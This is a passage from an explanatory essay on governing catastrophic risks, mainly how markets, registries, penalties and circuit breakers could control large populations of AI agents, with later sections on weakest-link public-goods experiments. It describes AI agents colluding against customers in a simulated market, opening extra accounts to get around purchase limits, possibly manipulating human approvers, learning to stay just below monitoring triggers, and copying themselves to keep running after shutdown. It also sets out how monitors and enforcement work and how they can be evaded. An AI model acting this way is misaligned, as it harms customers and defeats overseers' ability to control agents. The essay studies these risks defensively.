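Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Each node covered one piece of land. It chose a suitable model, predicted the land's condition, sometimes recommended what to do, and exchanged estimates with other nodes. The most prominent partner was Savimbo, which manages several community-led farming projects in Colombia. The team used GPT-4 to help turn expert advice, published research and field reports into a model. The model combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data to assess their environmental performance, so that donors and carbon credit buyers could decide what to fund.

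Kaufmann thinks the pilot confirmed the first steps of his plan, in which early users benefit immediately and their estimates then help those who join later. His evidence is that users kept calling to ask for a finished product, which shows demand but not accuracy. He says the team did not fully implement or validate the economy based on free energy or the trust models, but he thinks a small, controlled pilot can manage without them. However, some of the data came from projects that stood to gain from a good assessment, and a trust model would be useful for such data. A lack of funding kept the company from developing Fangorn further.

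More recent work has focused on checking plans. Walters and colleagues simulated traffic in which some cars had a "gatekeeper", a program that could override the driving software. Every five steps, the gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long, scored the risk to its own car and those nearby, and intervened if the risk passed a threshold. The driving software had no access to the preferences behind the score, which made them harder to exploit. Over 1,200 runs of each set-up, gatekeepers made the traffic as a whole safer, even when only a few cars had one.

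This is encouraging evidence for gatekeepers, but not yet for a shared world model. The gatekeepers had full information about the simulated traffic, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model is wrong. The researchers also chose the preferences themselves, by setting rewards for speed, distance and avoiding collisions.

In July 2025, ErUM-Data-Hub's research wiki entry *Gaia Lab* described the group's larger aim as a "safe global communication network of world models" that would reduce cascading catastrophic risks from misaligned AI agents. Other AI researchers are working on a narrower version. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes that AI agents do most of their training and testing inside a world model when real trials are costly, with occasional real trials to improve both the agent and the model. This resembles the checking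 step in Dalrymple's plan, but a model that one developer uses to train its own agents does not connect institutions. Many such models are also neural networks whose internal parts people can't interpret, whereas Gaia's designers assume models with named quantities that others can look up and reuse.

### Finding the first users

In a forum discussion of Gaia, a proposed network for sharing models, one of the designers conceded that the first people to join would gain little or nothing while it held few models. He preferred to let start-ups build separate tools first and agree on a common protocol once exchanging information was clearly worth money to them.

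A sceptical reader of a later account objected that the network would require scientists to change how they plan, fund and publish research, although most of them barely know the statistical methods it uses. Leventov agreed that overall success was unlikely, but expected the benefits of pooling to become so large that something like Gaia would emerge more or less by default. The reader thought this argument relied on too many hidden premises, and that a convincing early version of the network would be a better answer.

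Another reader asked for a concrete example of a cost that the network would remove. Kaufmann answered that investors in conservation have no trustworthy way to verify how much carbon a farm has stored. Leventov imagined a nutrition app that has to negotiate separately with every buyer of its data. Both examples suggest plausible businesses, but neither has much to do with catastrophe. Farmers who want to sell carbon credits have a reason to publish models of their soil. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to publish a model of how a nuclear crisis might escalate, and states have good reasons to keep theirs secret. A network that grew through ordinary commerce could therefore have many models of farms and supply chains but almost none of the gravest risks.

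### Collusion between agents

AI agents on a common network might also collude against the people they are supposed to serve. Kaufmann and Leventov accept that this is theoretically possible. They rely on six principles from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that collusion between AI systems is avoidable. Broadly, he thinks it is harder to sustain when the systems are numerous, differ in their abilities and roles, and have few chances to communicate or to build trust through repeated dealings.

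Kaufmann and Leventov believe that Gaia already follows Drexler's principles or could be adapted to do so. Its agents would be numerous and varied, but they would also trade repeatedly, exchange messages constantly and publish descriptions of their own abilities, which would help agents that wanted to collude. Kaufmann and Leventov had not worked out specific safeguards, which they called a research bet, and they said the principles themselves still needed formal proof.

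Competition could add to the danger because agents would earn more by supplying better models. Their developers would then have a reason to make them more general and capable, and a sufficiently general agent might get round the safeguards. Kaufmann and Leventov consider this a possible extra risk of Gaia compared with Dalrymple's plan. The newest of the five proposals, which relies on rules, markets and sanctions for AI agents, deals with such behaviour more directly.

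### Disputes about values

People can agree about what a policy will do and still disagree about whether to adopt it. If a dam would bring electricity to one country and dry up the rivers of another, a perfect shared model would only make the conflict clearer. Gaia's decision tools are meant to account for the preferences of everyone affected. Leventov admits that much work remains on deciding who counts as affected and how to weigh one group's preferences against another's. He does not claim that Gaia solves governance, and says it would use solutions from other projects, such as experiments in public input on AI.

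Kaufmann and Leventov give the decision tools considerable power. They compare them to regulators, which can make banks change how they model risk and can sometimes break up a company. Regulators get these powers from law, and companies can usually challenge their orders in court. A network protocol has no such authority, so governments would have to give it that authority and decide who could appeal. Even then, a shared model would be most useful where the parties already want roughly the same thing, as health ministries usually do when they are trying to contain an outbreak and need to know how one country's travel ban will affect the others.

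## Rules and markets for large populations of AI agents

A shared model does little to restrain agents with conflicting interests, and AI agents acting for different owners will often have them. The newest of the five proposals therefore focuses on the rules under which AI agents deal with one another. Its supporters begin by applying Helbing's point about banks to AI agents. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) write in *Institutional AI* that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default".

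*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance market in which many customers let AI agents choose their policies. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and a mass of agents switch to it at once. The insurer responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its price too. Each agent has found its user the best deal, as instructed, but together they have made the market unstable.

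Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that AGI might first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. For example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns these tasks and assembles a financial report. Developers who test agents one at a time might not notice when such a network acquires a dangerous ability.

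### The boundary with the human economy

Some of the same researchers had already considered how far to separate the agents' dealings from everyone else's. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be created deliberately or may emerge as people adopt agents. Its boundary may be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy can affect each other. Without a change of course, they expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy, which in practice would mean AI agents taking part in the existing human economy.

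One fear is a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall that briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices. If AI agents come to negotiate rents, wages and deliveries at similar speed, a crash among them could spread well beyond the stock market. Sealing the agents' economy off from the human one would prevent this, but would also make it useless, since agents could not book a hotel room or pay a supplier. Designers therefore have to choose which exchanges between the two to allow and on what terms.

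One option is to give the agents their own currency, which their owners could exchange for ordinary money only at regulated points, perhaps under human supervision. Losses in the agents' markets would then take longer to reach bank accounts. In high-risk sectors, regulators could also require tests in a sealed economy before agents enter an open one. But a currency controls only the flow of money, and an agent that runs a power station could cause a blackout without exchanging any. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues also propose letting agents get outside data only through vetted channels and having a person approve outputs such as payments or computer code before they take effect. They concede that the agents might produce far more requests for approval than people could check, or might manipulate the people checking them.

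No single actor can set the permeability of the whole economy. If one bank makes its agents use the separate currency while its competitors' agents pay in dollars, the bank may lose customers and the boundary will stay almost as open as before. Insulation also weakens as the agents' economy grows, because once most trade takes place inside it, a crash there directly affects most of the economy.

Fairness also matters for safety, because people who expect to lose in the agents' markets have a reason to trade outside them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work, in which every user starts with the same amount of agent currency. If two users' agents want the same hotel room, the agent that gives way receives some currency from the other and can spend it on something its user cares about more. Ideally, no user would end up preferring another's purchases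 and remaining currency to their own. But equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bidding, and people without agents would need some other way to take part.

### Four layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines dozens of measures in four layers. The first layer, market design, is meant to make harmful conduct expensive. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee for each one, because duplicates slow everyone else's searches and make them less accurate. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. A reputation system would record each agent's conduct, and the market could quickly exclude agents that broke trust.

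The market would also have circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or halt activity once a danger threshold is crossed. Possible triggers include a sudden jump in transactions or a group of agents monopolising a resource. The mildest response would raise costs or limit requests for particular agents or one part of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically trigger an analysis, and full trading would resume only after analysts had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

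The second layer consists of entry requirements for individual agents. Each agent would have to resist manipulation by other agents, and authorised overseers would need to be able to stop it. Stopping an agent also means stopping any work it has delegated to others, so the market needs a record of which agents are working for which others.

Monitoring and outside oversight form the third layer. Several independent bodies would have the power to investigate a market and intervene in it. Their software would look for signs such as a small group of agents becoming tightly connected, gathering resources and suddenly solving much harder problems. The last layer is the law, including liability, compulsory insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate, and international agreements.

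Tomašev and colleagues expect this combination to be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses a given danger one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four miss it one time in 10,000. But if a common flaw disables all four at once one time in a hundred, the danger gets through about a hundred times as often. A common flaw is a realistic worry because AI systems would work as judges, monitors and testers as well as traders, and many of them might run on the same few models.

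Competition could also undermine the safeguards. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate, but they admit the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance. Many of the measures they propose still need to be developed.

### Fines for colluding sellers

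Pierucci and colleagues offer a more specific design. They think it unwise to rely on rules written into an agent's instructions, because a capable agent may ignore a rule when it benefits from breaking it. They borrow Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's scheme for analysing rules, in which a full rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and the "or else", meaning the consequence of breaking the rule. Instructions in a prompt usually don't include a consequence.

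A "governance graph" is a public diagram of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and of the permitted moves between them. A published file, the manifest, sets out the rules for each move. A program called the Oracle checks public data for violations, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalty and records it. Neither program needs access to the agent's internal workings.

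The penalties must make violations unprofitable. If an agent gains Δ by breaking a rule, and the system detects the violation with probability p and then imposes a penalty S, it needs

pS ≥ Δ.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, compare the expected penalty for collusion with the gain from a single round. If two sellers each earn an extra $300 by colluding for one round and the chance of detection is one half, the penalty for each must be at least $600 to deter them. If they collude for five rounds and the chance of detection over that whole period is still one half, the penalty must be at least $3,000. Fines cannot deter a violation that is profitable enough or hard enough to detect, because owners cannot pay more than they have.

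Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a simulated market with two AI sellers and two goods. In each round, the sellers decided how much of each good to produce, and each good's price fell as their total output of it rose. They could see past prices, quantities and profits but could not send each other messages. In a similar earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, AI sellers divided the market by each specialising in one good, which left customers facing a near-monopoly in both.

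The new experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the sellers tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, the Oracle checked for signs of collusion, such as one seller dominating a good, and the Controller issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a seller for several rounds. Sellers could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competitive behaviour.

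GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against themselves and each other in six pairings, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
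| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played against itself. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. If enforcement had no effect, all six scores would move in the same direction by chance about once in 32 times.

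Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, about eight penalties per run, and suspended sellers 12 times. It intervened in all but nine runs. The system seems to have worked more by repeatedly correcting sellers than by deterring them in advance.

The result is good evidence that penalties can succeed where a written ban fails, but it probably overstates how well they would work elsewhere. The collusion score uses the same two measures, concentration and specialisation, that helped to trigger the fines, so some sellers may have learned to avoid the trigger without competing much harder. Profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests more competition, but part of the fall came from the fines. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in trial runs of the same game. The models were small and are now over a year old, so stronger models might be better at finding loopholes.

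The sellers also received a notice every round about what the Oracle was monitoring and how to regain good standing. Tomašev and colleagues, however, want to keep the exact triggers secret, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. A regulator could publish the rules and penalties but hide the thresholds, though companies would then find it harder to check that the regulator treated everyone alike.

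### What each kind of authority can enforce

The simulated market had one operator that saw every sale and could fine every seller. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework at the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, explain why real markets often lack such an operator. They sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much common authority governs the agents.

| Tier | Common authority | What it can enforce | What it cannot do |
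|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation runs every agent | Permissions, message formats, full logs, shutdown and rollback | Predict everything its agents will do together |
| Federation | A contract or platform binds all members | Entry conditions, shared identities, quotas, delays, market-wide halts | See inside members' systems, or easily undo completed deals |
| Open environment | None | Each organisation can only restrict its own agents and refuse to deal with others | Identify, stop or sanction everyone's agents |

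In mid-2026, most of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted were using agents for internal work or for narrow tasks such as answering customers' questions. They rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. But a company can move to a less protected tier without noticing. For example, when a customer sends an AI agent to talk to a company's chatbot, the chatbot is dealing with a system that the company does not control.

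Agents that share a resource in a federation face a tragedy of the commons, so the rules have to bind every member. Members are even less likely to police collusion themselves, since the colluding companies profit at their customers' expense. Reid and colleagues report that margins in German petrol markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. They therefore want the platform to monitor prices across all its members.

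The collusion experiment belongs in the federated tier. It offers little guidance on an open environment, where nobody could have collected the fines.

### Identity, records, liability and reversal

Every penalty depends on knowing whose agent broke the rules. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, each agent has a cryptographic identifier that nobody can forge, and a registry links it to a person or company. Agents created by other agents inherit the link. Without these links, a banned agent could return under a new name, or one owner could pose as many people and write favourable reviews of itself. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

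Investigators also need compatible records from different companies. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation cryptographically sign a log of its agents' actions. The signature commits the organisation to its log and reveals later tampering, but does not prove that the log was accurate. Comparing both sides' logs of the same deal would expose some false entries, unless the two sides had colluded.

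Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law to address liability, since it holds a firm responsible even when no single employee caused the harm. The analogy works well for a group of agents with one owner, but less well when a hundred owners' agents each make a reasonable purchase and together cause a shortage, because those owners never formed a firm and have no common assets. An insurance pool could compensate the victims, but it would give each owner only a weak reason to be careful.

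Some mistakes by AI agents are easier to reverse than to resolve through a dispute. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Once the deal is final, the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel before the deal became final, but it would also slow trade. Delays help only with actions that can wait, and no one can take back leaked data or medicine that a patient has swallowed.

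### A run on a scarce medicine

Suppose 200 hospitals use AI agents to buy an antibiotic on one online market. Each hospital needs 45 packs a day, 9,000 in all, and suppliers deliver 10,000. One morning, news breaks of a factory fire. Every agent has instructions to avoid running out, so each immediately tries to buy a reserve of 450 packs. Their orders would total 90,000 packs, and the first 22 agents to order would take almost the whole day's supply.

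The market's monitoring software detects the danger from the pattern of orders. No agent has broken a rule or contacted another, so a check on any single hospital would find nothing wrong. Within seconds, the first circuit breaker limits each hospital to 50 packs a day. These limits add up to the 10,000 packs available and still cover every hospital's normal use.

Some agents then open extra accounts to get around the limit. With ten accounts, a hospital could buy 500 packs. The registry shows which accounts belong to the same hospital, so the market can apply the limit to each hospital rather than each account. Without a reliable registry, throttling would mostly restrict the hospitals whose agents followed the rules.

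Suppose the agents next start bidding for wholesalers' reserves, and prices keep climbing. The market halts all automated purchases of the drug, while pharmacists can still place urgent orders themselves. Analysts find from the logs that most of the agents run on the same model and reacted to the same news report. They cancel the large orders still in the cooling-off period and reopen the market with the limit in place. Packs already out of the warehouse stay where they are unless the buyers agree to return them.

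People have to make the hardest decisions in this sequence. A hospital with a real outbreak may need 200 packs, and someone has to decide within hours whether its request is hoarding. A false alarm would interrupt the supply of a medicine. The market's operators would have to weigh that harm against the damage from acting too late, with few past cases to learn from.

### From one market to the world

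The hospitals' market can enforce its limit because one operator sees every order. If a supplier offered its stock on a second market with no limit, the agents could buy there. To prevent this, the two markets would need a common registry and an agreement to halt trading together. Worldwide protection would require the same of every large market.

As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no widely trusted body that issued identities to AI agents. Technical standards for such identities exist, but each company has little reason to register agents it does not run. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might repeat the success of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that gives websites free security certificates and became almost universal. But an agent registry would have a harder task than this comparison suggests, because Let's Encrypt only has to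 check automatically that an applicant controls a web address. The registry would have to verify the legal identity of owners all over the world and tell everyone quickly when it withdrew an identity.

A single registry would be vulnerable to capture. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a powerful group of AI agents, could take over the central infrastructure and use it against others. Several linked registries would reduce that danger, but agents could then apply to whichever one had the laxest checks. A worldwide halt would also be difficult, because no operator can stop activity on all platforms. Reid and colleagues found it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

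Rules are easiest to enforce on agents hosted abroad when their owners want access to a market. The market can require a foreign owner to deposit a bond before trading, then collect any penalty from it without going to a foreign court. Outside the market, the owner answers mainly to the country where it operates, and that country may have little interest in regulating its agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for international agreements that leave no safe havens, but these would face the same political obstacles as the treaty on superintelligence.

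OpenClaw, a free program that lets anyone run an AI agent, shows how widely such agents can spread. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a count of more than 135,000 publicly exposed installations in 82 countries. Ruan compared the institutions around OpenClaw with 64 functions derived from Talcott Parsons' sociological theory of what keeps a society going. At most 19 per cent of the functions were present, mostly technical ones, and nothing coordinated them. A different theory would produce a different list of functions, so the percentage means little on its own. Ruan also observes that some provisions in existing AI rules presuppose a single jurisdiction or a fixed human owner, which is easier to check and more troubling than the percentage.

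Some owners will stay outside any system. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat unknown agents as untrustworthy and deal only through infrastructure they trust. If enough companies did so, outsiders would lose business and have a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions drew in reluctant states. Exclusion does not work on someone who wants to cause damage and does not need to trade. It would also do little against an agent that copied itself, paid for its own computing and kept running after its owner tried to shut it down. For that case, Reid and colleagues recommend spending limits and less capable models, but only the people who deploy an agent can adopt those measures, and a reckless or hostile owner would not.

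## Can independent actors prevent a catastrophe that one of them could cause?

The harm one reckless owner, laboratory or state can do depends on how its conduct combines with everyone else's. Sometimes the others can make up for its failure, and independent actors may then be able to prevent a catastrophe without anyone in charge. In other cases, a single failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, however careful the others are.

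### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is the smallest individual contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest.

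Suppose three villages put 2, 3 and 5 units of effort into flood protection. If they all pump water out of the same valley, they get 10 units of protection. If each builds one stretch of a shared sea wall, the sea comes over the lowest stretch, so they get only 2. If each designs a flood warning system that all three could use, they will choose the best one and get 5.

In his 2007 Carnegie Council talk, *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett similarly contrasts the incentives behind asteroid deflection, polio eradication and climate policy.

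Climate change depends mostly on total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so extra cuts in one country can offset a shortfall in another. Asteroid defence depends on the best single effort. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in the magazine Resources, argues that if an asteroid were going to hit in 25 years and almost certainly cause human extinction, a single country would have reason enough to deflect it alone. This is convincing for an asteroid of that size. With a smaller one, countries far from the likely point of impact would have less reason to pay, and a botched deflection could move the impact from one country to another.

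Preventing an engineered pandemic depends on the weakest actor, because a pathogen that escapes from one careless laboratory can infect people everywhere. Once a pandemic has begun, a vaccine from the best research team can protect everyone, while slowing the spread takes effort from many governments. The layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish may therefore need different arrangements, even for the same danger.

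In theory, people should be least tempted to leave the effort to others under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who contributes less than the rest also reduces their own benefit. They should be most tempted under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The result offers only limited reassurance about pandemics, because it assumes that everyone wants the protection. A government that considers the danger exaggerated has little reason to match the others' care, and a group that wants to release a pathogen has no reason to.

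### One failure among many

Suppose that each of n actors has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Actors | At least one failure in a year | At least one failure in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 200 | 87% | more than 99.9% |

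The 1 per cent is invented, but any constant chance of failure leads to the same problem as the number of actors grows. To bring the yearly risk from 200 actors down to 1 per cent, each would have to fail only about once in 20,000 years. Improving most of them is not enough, because if 190 became perfectly safe and the other ten stayed as they were, the yearly risk would still be 9.6 per cent.

This is slightly milder than Hirshleifer's strict rule, under which only an improvement by the weakest actor helps. Here any actor's improvement helps a little, but it cannot make up for another actor's failure. Limiting how many actors have a dangerous capability can therefore matter as much as improving the behavior of those who have it. Bostrom's argument for preventive policing concerns the extreme case, in which almost anyone could cause the disaster.

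Real failures are seldom independent, and the effect depends on why. They can share a cause, such as a recession that cuts safety budgets everywhere. Suppose each actor's risk is 0.5 per cent in nine years out of ten and 5.5 per cent in the tenth, which still averages 1 per cent. More of the failures then happen in the same years. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, this clustering reduces the average yearly chance of catastrophe with 200 actors, but only from 87 to 67 per cent.

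When one successful effort is enough to prevent a catastrophe, a shared cause of failure makes the risk much worse, as it does when layered safeguards have a common flaw. If three countries each send a mission to deflect an asteroid, they gain little from the extra attempts if all their rockets have the same hidden fault.

Actors can also affect one another's chance of failure. If rumours of one state's secret weapons programme lead nine others to take more risks, and the yearly chance of failure rises from 1 to 3 per cent for each of the ten, the chance that at least one fails in a given year rises from 9.6 to 26 per cent. Caution can spread too, for example when laboratories share reports of near misses. But even if this halved the failure rate of all 200 actors, the yearly risk that at least one fails would still be 63 per cent.

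### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Most experiments on shared catastrophe have studied total effort. They usually use the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group loses with some probability unless its members' combined contributions reach a target. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*.

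In one experiment, students were put in groups of six and given €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid in at least €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group. Players knew this probability from the start.

A fair share of the target is €20, so a group that pays leaves each member with a certain €20. If nobody pays, each member keeps €40 with probability 1 − r, where r is the chance of loss. Paying is better on average when

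20 > 40(1 − r), or r > 0.5.

| Chance of loss | Average outcome if nobody pays | Outcome if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10 per cent risk acted reasonably, at least in money terms. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because those groups gave up an average of €16 per person even though paying a fair share was in each member's own interest, provided that the others paid theirs. A player who held back the last €20 would cause the group to miss the target and would expect to keep only €4. But everyone paying nothing is also a stable outcome, because a single player can contribute at most €40, which is not enough to save the group. Each member's best choice therefore depends on whether they can trust the others to pay.

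If avoiding a loss costs a fraction f of what people have, and the loss would take everything, paying is better on average when r, the probability of the loss if they don't pay, is greater than f. In the experiment f was one half. The cost of preventing many real catastrophes is a much smaller share of the world's wealth, so prevention can be worthwhile even when the probability is low. But real costs and losses are unequal, and a government that would pay most of the cost may expect to suffer little of the damage.

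### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups do much better when they know the target and can talk. In their experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the players made non-binding proposals for the group total and non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

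Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. For others, the number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it only after they had contributed. The experiment also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss.

| What the players did not know | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
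| Number of chips needed | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did no harm, but uncertainty about how many chips were needed to prevent it did great harm, because it removed each player's incentive to buy the expensive chips. If the group is known to need 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 15 each, a player who skips the five expensive ones saves €5 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. The chip also pays everyone €0.05. The buyer therefore gets only €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, although the ten players together get €2.

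Not knowing the threshold also changed the players' promises. They pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but bought only 7.7. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this to climate negotiations, in which governments agree on an ambitious goal, pledge less than it requires and may then deliver less than they pledged.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found a milder effect in a ten-round game with 40 groups of six. Ninety per cent of groups reached the target when players knew it was $120. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent paid in $120, the average target, but the average group contribution fell only from $119 to $101. Uncertainty therefore does not always make cooperation collapse, and the size of the drop depends on the game.

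Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay in a narrower range. A range of $84 to $156 made little difference, but a range of $108 to $132 raised contributions to $124, and 70 per cent of groups reached $120. With ten groups per condition, the higher success rate could be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of groups contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. Scientists would need to locate a real threshold very precisely to have even this effect, which they can't do for most global risks.

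An unknown threshold is even more harmful when the smallest contribution decides the outcome. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) compared this weakest-link rule in the laboratory with a rule that adds contributions together. They attribute the difference to nobody being able to make up for one low contributor under the weakest-link rule.

All of these experiments used small stakes and mostly equal players, so they provide little evidence of how often states would succeed, but better evidence of which conditions help. Communication worked when each player had a selfish reason to keep promises, but did little when players lost little by breaking them.

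### Local sanctions against one global body

If fear of crossing the threshold isn't enough to make actors contribute, someone has to punish those who don't. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, used a mathematical model to compare punishment by one global body with punishment by many local ones. They found that local bodies were more effective, which is among the clearest theoretical results in favour of polycentric governance.

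The model has 100 individuals who meet in groups of four. If an individual's starting wealth is 1, contributing costs 0.1. If fewer than three of the four contribute, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses what they have left. Some individuals contribute, some don't, and some, called punishers, contribute and also pay a tax of 0.03 to support an institution that fines non-contributors 0.3. Individuals tend to copy those who are doing better and occasionally change their behaviour at random.

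An institution works only if at least a quarter of its potential supporters are punishers, meaning they pay the tax. A global institution therefore needs 25 punishers among the 100 individuals, while a local institution needs only one in its group of four.

| Chance of loss when a group fails | Groups that succeed with one global body | Groups that succeed with local bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
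| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

The gap is large at low risk because the global body is hard to start and maintain. It needs at least 25 punishers. If there are only ten, it does not exist, but about 35 per cent of randomly formed groups contain at least one punisher and so have a working local body. If the global body does form, almost everyone starts to contribute. The punishers are then paying a tax that no longer seems needed, and they lose out to those who contribute without paying it. Once their number falls below 25, the body collapses and free riding returns. At high risk, actors contribute mainly because they fear the loss, and the choice of institution hardly matters.

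The result depends most on the assumption that each group can save itself. Milinski and Marotzke point out this assumption in a paper that tested the idea on people, noting that reaching its climate target doesn't help the Netherlands if Germany misses its own. If all 25 groups had to succeed, as in the weakest-actor case, and each group's success was independent of the others', the chance of avoiding catastrophe with local bodies and a 20 per cent risk would be 0.566²⁵, or less than one in a million. Even the 97.6 per cent success rate at high risk would give only a 54 per cent chance that every group succeeded.

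Punishment in the model is also very cheap. One punisher who pays a tax of 0.03 can fine three others 0.3 each, a total of 30 times the tax. Each fine is three times the cost of contributing, so contributing is worthwhile whether or not anyone fears the catastrophe. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) used larger groups and limited the total penalty to twice the money collected, and local institutions helped much less. Without any institution, the risk had to reach about 0.76 before half the groups succeeded. Local punishment lowered that figure only to about 0.70, local rewards to 0.68, and letting each group vote on whether to reward or punish to 0.64.

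*Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021) also found local schemes better than global ones at every level of risk, but it studies the same kind of game, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, address the missing feature more directly by modelling institutions whose power to punish covers a smaller area than the damage. They found that the institutions' reach strongly affected whether the commons survived.

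Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, put 396 students in groups of nine. Each group had a common target of €180 and a 90 per cent chance of losing everything if it missed the target. They divided most groups into three teams of three. When each team could earn a reward for getting close to its own €60 share, groups paid in significantly more than €180 on average, and more than undivided groups did.

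This supports Elinor Ostrom's view that local benefits can drive global cooperation, but the comparison changed both the division into teams and the reward. The experimenters also provided the reward, €6.40 per player or about €58 per group. Energy savings could similarly reward a city for cutting emissions, but a laboratory would save hardly anything comparable by turning down a dangerous experiment.

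In another version, teams could vote to fine other teams. They did so almost once a round, with no overall benefit. Each fine applied to every member of a team, and members who had paid their fair share then contributed less. Sanctions on whole countries similarly hurt people who had no part in the decision being punished. The result doesn't refute the model, because the model's local bodies fine only the free riders in their own group.

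### Why the ozone treaty worked

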